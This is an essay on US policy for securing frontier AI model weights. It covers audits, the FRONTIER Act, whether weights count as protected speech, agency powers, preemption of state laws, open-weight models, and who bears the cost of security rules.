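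A written security policy is weak evidence that a company follows it. The Defense Department had let its contractors confirm their own compliance with cybersecurity rules, but in 2019 auditors examined a sample and found that some companies hadn't even set up multi-factor login. The findings led the department to require outside assessments of many contractors under the certification scheme it is now phasing in.

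An auditor of a frontier developer could start with the company's register of weights and checkpoints, then search the storage systems for copies that aren't on it. The auditor could then compare the list of people allowed to open the weights with the logs of who did. To test a limit on outgoing data, the auditor could try to send out a dummy file as large as the model. These checks don't require the auditor to take a copy of the weights, which would create another target for thieves.

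To check for tampering, an auditor would want records of who changed the training code, who approved each change, and where the data came from. The records should also show whether an AI model wrote any of the code or graded the results. An auditor who came only after the run would depend entirely on these records, so at least one visit should take place during training.

Government reviews of a model's capabilities, like the Commission's evaluations in the EU, can't replace these checks. If the NSA received a full copy of a model for its tests under the American AI Security Act, the government's systems would need protection at least as strong as the developer's. Testing on the developer's premises would usually be safer.

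The FRONTIER Act gets much of this right. Auditors and verifiers could examine records and systems, interview staff and read unredacted documents. The company could require annual auditors to work on its premises and could limit their copying and note-taking. These precautions protect secrets, but an auditor who can't take notes will struggle to justify a critical finding. The rules for verifiers are better because security restrictions must be narrowly tailored and verifiers must report any material limit on their access. Congress could apply these rules to the annual audit too.

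Rented data centres need another provision. The bill requires developers to give auditors access, but a developer may not be able to let an auditor into a building it doesn't own. Congress could either apply the duty directly to the building's owner or forbid developers to train at sites whose owners refuse inspection. The second approach would also work for sites abroad, where a US regulator has no right of entry.

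Even a thorough audit can miss things. Researchers who tested the scanning tools used to certify companies that handle card payments found that some didn't reliably detect known weaknesses. Companies with serious problems could therefore still receive certificates. A regulator could reduce this risk by planting flaws in a test system and checking whether each auditor finds them before licensing that auditor. The regulator could also protect employees who report violations, because they may know about a shortcut the company hid from its auditor.

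### The bills and the new Congress

Like the export and DNA screening bills, these proposals lapse on 3 January 2027 unless they become law first. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and thought a combined AI bill could reach a vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By mid-November the FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties.

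Democrats won the House and Senate in November and will take over both chambers and their committee leadership in January, while President Trump remains in office. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, will be one of the new members of Congress. His federal proposals include independently verified safety standards and fines for violating them. Neither the plans developers write for themselves under SB 53 nor the voluntary accord provides these.

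## What limits do free speech, statutory authority and open models set?

If Congress or a state makes security standards binding, companies can argue in court that the standards restrict speech or that an agency has exceeded its powers. Other critics think security rules make little sense when anyone can download a capable model, or that the law should regulate something other than training. These objections are much stronger against some duties than others. For example, requiring a company to secure its weights is legally very different from forbidding it to publish them.

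### Are model weights speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech from government restriction, and in the 1990s courts had to decide whether that included software. The government required a licence to export encryption programs and treated posting one on the internet as an export. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish his encryption program, Snuffle, without asking permission. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that his source code, the form of a program that people write and read, was expressive. It therefore held that the licensing rules were an unlawful *prior restraint*, a government barrier that stops speech before it happens. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so the ruling never became binding precedent.

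Two later rulings gave more weight to what a program does. In 2000 another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment covers source code, but said judges should also consider the code's function. In 2001 a third court upheld an order that stopped a magazine from posting a program for unlocking DVDs, because the law targeted the program's function rather than the ideas in it.

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes from these cases that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not weights. It compares weights to object code, which is written for machines. The Bernstein court left open whether object code is protected, although the paper says the court declined to protect it. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) also argues that weights function mainly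 as instructions to a machine.

Model weights can't be denied First Amendment protection just because people can't read them. A digital music file is also a long list of numbers, and the First Amendment protects the recording because of what people hear when a machine plays it. A Lawfare essay uses similar reasoning to argue that language models are pure speech, though it treats models of subjects such as proteins more like scientific data. *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make* (Özden, 2026) argues that Anthropic is engaging in expression when it trains Claude on a written constitution of values. That argument applies better to a company's choice of values than to a model's knowledge of virology.

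The Supreme Court hasn't ruled on any of this. Mark and Scher's paper is also less authoritative than its detail suggests. Scher's institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), presents it on a page titled *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, which describes it as a starting point on a subject outside the publishing team's expertise. MIRI also campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, so it has an interest in finding that restrictions are lawful.

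### Guarding a secret or licensing a publication

A duty to guard weights may not restrict speech. Suppose a law requires two people to approve every transfer of an unreleased model. The developer already wants to keep that model secret, so the law doesn't stop it from saying anything. The duty would restrain speech only if it continued after the developer had decided to publish the model, so a statute should end the duty at that point.

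Laws that make companies publish their security plans are more exposed to a free-speech challenge than laws that require security measures directly, because free-speech law also limits when the government can compel speech. In 2024 an appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they moderated certain kinds of content. Courts are more tolerant of laws that require companies to disclose plain facts about their business, and a description of access controls is closer to that than a policy on hate speech is. Still, a legislature that chose disclosure because it seemed less burdensome may have taken on more constitutional risk. A confidential report to a regulator would be legally safer than a public document.

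In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any regime for licensing their publication should include First Amendment protections. This is sensible, because such a regime could survive a later court ruling that weights are speech.

The courts have already worked out what such protections look like. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's film censorship system after a cinema manager showed a film without submitting it to the state board. From that case and later ones, Mark and Scher derive four safeguards for a licensing scheme:

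- clear standards for approving or refusing
- a prompt decision
- review by a court
- a burden on the government to justify a refusal.

A 30-day government review with published test thresholds could meet the first two. To meet the others, the agency should have to go to court to block publication, instead of leaving the developer to sue. An export letter that takes effect immediately and gives no reasons would do badly on all four.

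A court might strike down the licence even if its procedure is sound. If the rule singles out a subject, such as biological weapons, a court may require the government to show that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, a test few laws pass. Mark and Scher are encouraged by a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful ways to settle disputes. The government didn't have to prove that an attack was imminent. But that ban covered help given to particular groups, and the Court stressed that people could still speak independently of them. Publishing a model's weights makes them available to everyone, and most people have no connection with terrorism.

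A ban on publication would face an even harder test. When the government tried to stop the *New York Times* from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, the decisive opinions required proof of direct, immediate and irreparable damage. The government would have difficulty meeting that test with a forecast that somebody may eventually misuse a model.

For free speech purposes, rules on training data fall somewhere between duties to guard models and licensing. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) treats a developer's choice of training data and safeguards as editorial control, like a newspaper's choice of articles. If a court agreed, a duty to remove hazardous biology data would have to be narrow. In *Deep Ignorance*, a word list alone removed nearly twice as much material as the two-stage filter, so a law that required only a word list might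 fail for suppressing harmless material without good reason. A duty to test the finished model restricts much less, since the developer can still train on any data.

### Which agency could impose the duty?

A US agency has only the powers that Congress gives it, and the Supreme Court has recently become stricter about deciding whether Congress has given them. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), it held that the Environmental Protection Agency needed clear authorisation from Congress to push power companies from coal towards other energy sources. Under this *major questions doctrine*, an agency can't base a large new power on vague wording in an old statute. Two years later, in *Loper Bright*, the Court told judges to interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading.

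The Commerce Department would have no obvious statute to cite if it ordered every frontier developer to meet SL3 next month. NIST sets voluntary standards and can't penalise anyone. The Defense Production Act lets the president ask companies questions and secure scarce supplies, but weights are hardly scarce because they are easy to copy. Mark and Scher are certain that a licensing system for AI would raise a major question. A rule that made a handful of companies secure their own files might not, because it wouldn't reshape an industry, but it would still need a statute behind it.

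*Loper Bright* also applies to new laws. If the FRONTIER Act passed with its unclear power to set "minimum requirements", a judge would decide how far that power went, possibly years later, and wouldn't have to accept the department's view.

Even when an agency has clear authority, using it can take a long time. An important new rule normally goes through two White House reviews of up to 90 days each, with a public comment period of 30 to 60 days between them. Together these can take up to 240 days, not counting the time to draft the rule and answer the comments. Collecting information from ten or more companies needs separate approval. Mark and Scher say this can take 208 days, but the steps they list add up to 268 once the budget office's review is included. There may be fewer than ten frontier developers in the country, but this approval could still be required because the budget office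 presumes that a question put to a whole industry reaches at least ten companies.

Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI rules from much of this. Outcome-based rules would reduce the need for exemptions, because an agency that requires companies to stop a certain class of attacker doesn't have to write a new rule each time the best defence changes.

### What the Atomic Energy Act offers

Congress has passed a strict secrecy law covering private research before. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress rewrote in 1954, controls "Restricted Data", information about the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons and the production of their materials. This information is *born secret*, which means it is secret without anyone having to classify it. It can be secret even if a private researcher worked it out without government help. The 1954 version allowed cleared companies to use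 some of it for civilian power.

The Atomic Energy Act's "born secret" rule for nuclear weapons information shows that Congress can regulate privately held knowledge from the moment it exists. No AI law does this for training methods, and it is unclear whether courts would accept the same rule for AI. The main test of the nuclear rule came in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. A federal judge blocked publication, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material, so no higher court ruled on whether the rule is constitutional.

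The danger of a hydrogen bomb was also much better established than the harm from a leaked training method, which is still a prediction. A leaked bomb design isn't enough to build a bomb, because the materials are very hard to get, but people can try out many AI research ideas on rented chips. AI research also overlaps with ordinary computer science, so a born-secret category for "frontier training methods" would cover a lot of university work, where free-speech protection is strongest. Applying the category only to secrets that companies already keep would be easier to defend.

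The Act's rules for power stations may be a more useful model than its secrecy rules. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires private plants to be capable of defeating a specified attacker, known as the design basis threat, which is very close to writing a RAND security level into law. But under the commission's rules, an operator doesn't have to protect its reactor against attacks by an enemy of the United States, including a foreign government, and defence against states is left to the government. The nuclear precedent therefore supports requiring something like SL3 much more strongly than it supports making a private company pay for SL4 or SL5 alone.

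### Would federal law replace the state laws?

Congress can displace state law, but the president can't do so by executive order. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a year of attempts to displace state AI laws without Congress. Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed in December 2025, created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened some of their broadband funding. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement that would treat some state laws as already displaced. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the commission has no power to do this. Although none of these measures is a statute, they may have had an effect, since Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on the lawsuits against it.

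As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. A minimum security standard doesn't obviously fall under any of these, so California could arguably require SL3 protection for weights but lose the power to tighten its milder disclosure rules. Congress probably doesn't intend that result. Representative Trahan's outline of 19 November would set a federal floor and leave more protective state laws in force. But a state law might require stronger defences than the federal one but allow slower incident reports, and someone would have to decide whether it was more protective.

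In arguing for one national rule, the tech trade group CCIA estimates that displacing state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the figure rests on the group's own assumptions. The estimate covers AI laws of every kind, so it is of almost no use for judging the cost of protecting weights.

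Opponents of displacing state AI laws can point to July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objects even to a three-year ban. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he told a panel that Keith (2026) covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Yet Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, and PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports a similar position from the country's governors. Stolen weights pose that kind of risk, so there is less disagreement over weight security than over most AI law, provided the federal rule requires security. Replacing the state laws with another disclosure rule would stop states from doing better and achieve little in return.

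### When the developer publishes the weights

A duty to prevent theft has no purpose once anyone can download the model, but other duties still make sense. Filtering hazardous data matters more for an open model, because its developer can't add safeguards to copies that other people hold. Testing also matters more, because the results can change what happens only if they come before publication. A developer that plans to publish needs to protect the model against tampering until then, because any changes an attacker makes would reach every user. The developer could also publish a digital fingerprint of the genuine weights, so that users can check their copies.

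In July 2026, while the US government was considering limits on Chinese open models, nearly 150 companies signed a letter organised by Nvidia defending open weights. OpenAI and Google signed some days after it came out (Masnick, 2026, *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*). The letter (copy hosted by Microsoft, 2026) argues that American leadership in AI depends on a strong open ecosystem rather than on one frontier model. People can inspect open models, adapt them and run them on their own machines, so they don't depend on a single supplier.

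An example of that last point came a month earlier, in June, when Anthropic withdrew its two models and businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, recommend open models as one hedge against such losses, though they warn that governments may restrict those models too. Many of the signatories also have money at stake. Hindustan Times' *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI* notes that Nvidia benefits from many small developers, because they all need chips.

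Anthropic didn't sign. Its chief executive opposes a ban but wants mandatory safety testing, chip controls and action against distillation. Masnick replies that this would ban everything that makes open models good. Anthropic does have a commercial interest in weaker open competitors, but the argument for testing doesn't depend on its motives. A company can withdraw or repair a model that runs on its own servers, and it can't do either once the weights are published and others have copies.

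Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters, shows what such a check could involve. Its developer, Moonshot AI, announced it on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. British and American government testers published a preliminary assessment of the model's hacking ability on 23 July. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times.

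This result is a good reason to test open models before publication, because one could sometimes break into a weakly defended network without human help. It is also a reason not to impose a ban, since that model was well behind the closed ones. Perhaps most usefully, the testers finished within a week, so a short review needn't delay a release by much. But the assessment was preliminary and covered only cyberattacks, and biological testing could take longer.

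A US licence wouldn't bind Moonshot. American developers would have to wait for approval while Chinese models stayed available, unless Beijing imposed its own limits. According to Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Beijing was reportedly considering some. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a voluntary bargain instead. AI companies would get protection from antitrust law so that they could cooperate against theft and distillation. In return, they would publish capable models on a regular schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. A voluntary bargain would raise fewer free-speech problems than a compulsory licence, but a company could refuse it and publish without the evaluation.

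### Should law govern uses, models or companies?

Some critics would punish harmful conduct rather than regulate training. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) points out that the government's own complaints about Chinese developers concerned fraudulent access to American models and smuggled chips, not open weights. Laws against fraud and smuggling already cover both. This is a fair criticism of a ban on open models, but rules on use don't protect weights from theft, because a foreign intelligence service that steals a model won't obey them and American courts can't easily punish it.

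Most existing AI laws use training compute to decide which models they cover. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that training compute is becoming a poor measure. OpenAI's o1-mini, which could outperform many frontier models in mathematics and coding, was almost certainly below the threshold of 10^26 operations. Models can also improve by using more computing power on each answer, which a training threshold does not count. Training compute is also difficult to count. A developer may restart a failed run from a checkpoint, or use one model to write training data for another, and lawmakers have to decide which of those operations to include.

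One proposal would regulate large developers as companies, based on a measure such as annual research spending. Its proponents estimate that this would cover five to ten firms in the United States. The approach suits security particularly well because an intruder who gets into a company's network can take a small model as easily as a large one, along with research secrets that can't be measured by counting training operations.

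Ball (2025) turned the idea into a draft statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*. It would apply to companies that had spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over three years. Their published frameworks would have to cover unreleased weights, "sensitive artifacts", and the origins of data and code. Theft of weights would count as a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt. The draft is broader than the state laws on these points, but like them it lets each company choose its level of security. It would also suspend some state AI laws for three years. Ball, a former White House adviser, has since joined OpenAI, which the law would cover.

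Each approach misses something.

| Case | Rule on uses | Rule on models above 10^26 operations | Rule on companies that spend $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign agency steals a frontier model from a large developer | Applies only to the thief | Developer must guard it | Developer must guard it |
| A thief takes a large developer's small but very capable model | Applies only to the thief | No duty | Developer must guard it |
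| A start-up trains one frontier model and spends little else | Applies only to later misuse | Developer must guard it | No duty |
| A university trains a hazardous biological model | Applies only to later misuse | No duty | No duty |

A company-size test could realistically miss a start-up. At the chip prices used earlier, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million, so a start-up could train a frontier-sized model and stay far below $1 billion. A security duty could therefore apply to any company that meets either the compute test or the size test, while small biological models would need a separate rule based on their data. Ball and Ramakrishnan's evidence shows that compute thresholds have weaknesses, but nobody has yet tried a frontier AI law that relies on company size alone.

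### Who would bear the cost?

Strict security requirements could help the largest developers by making it harder for others to compete. Much of the cost is fixed, because a guarded facility and a monitoring team cost roughly the same however many models a company sells. Nobody has published a reliable price for SL3, let alone SL5, but a programme costing $50 million a year, for example, would take 5 per cent of the budget of a developer that spends $1 billion and 0.25 per cent for one that spends $20 billion. This effect on competition is plausible, but nobody has measured it. A legislature could reduce it by offering shared secure facilities or free government testing, as it already does for some defence contractors.

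Critics also fear that security rules will slow researchers. Farahany writes in her newsletter that after some election research at Stanford University was said to have broken the law, the university required legal review of all such work, and the research stopped. This is one anecdote from another field, but it shows that an institution can respond to legal risk by banning more than the law does. A university that feared penalties for mishandling a model might refuse to host one.

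Trusted foreign researchers could keep working under a rule that requires individual background checks and limits what any one employee can copy, but not under a rule based on nationality. People who defend networks need to use capable models but seldom need a copy of a closed model's weights, so a duty to guard the weights would hardly affect them. The June export order did the most obvious harm to these users by restricting access to the models, which a law on weight security doesn't have to do.
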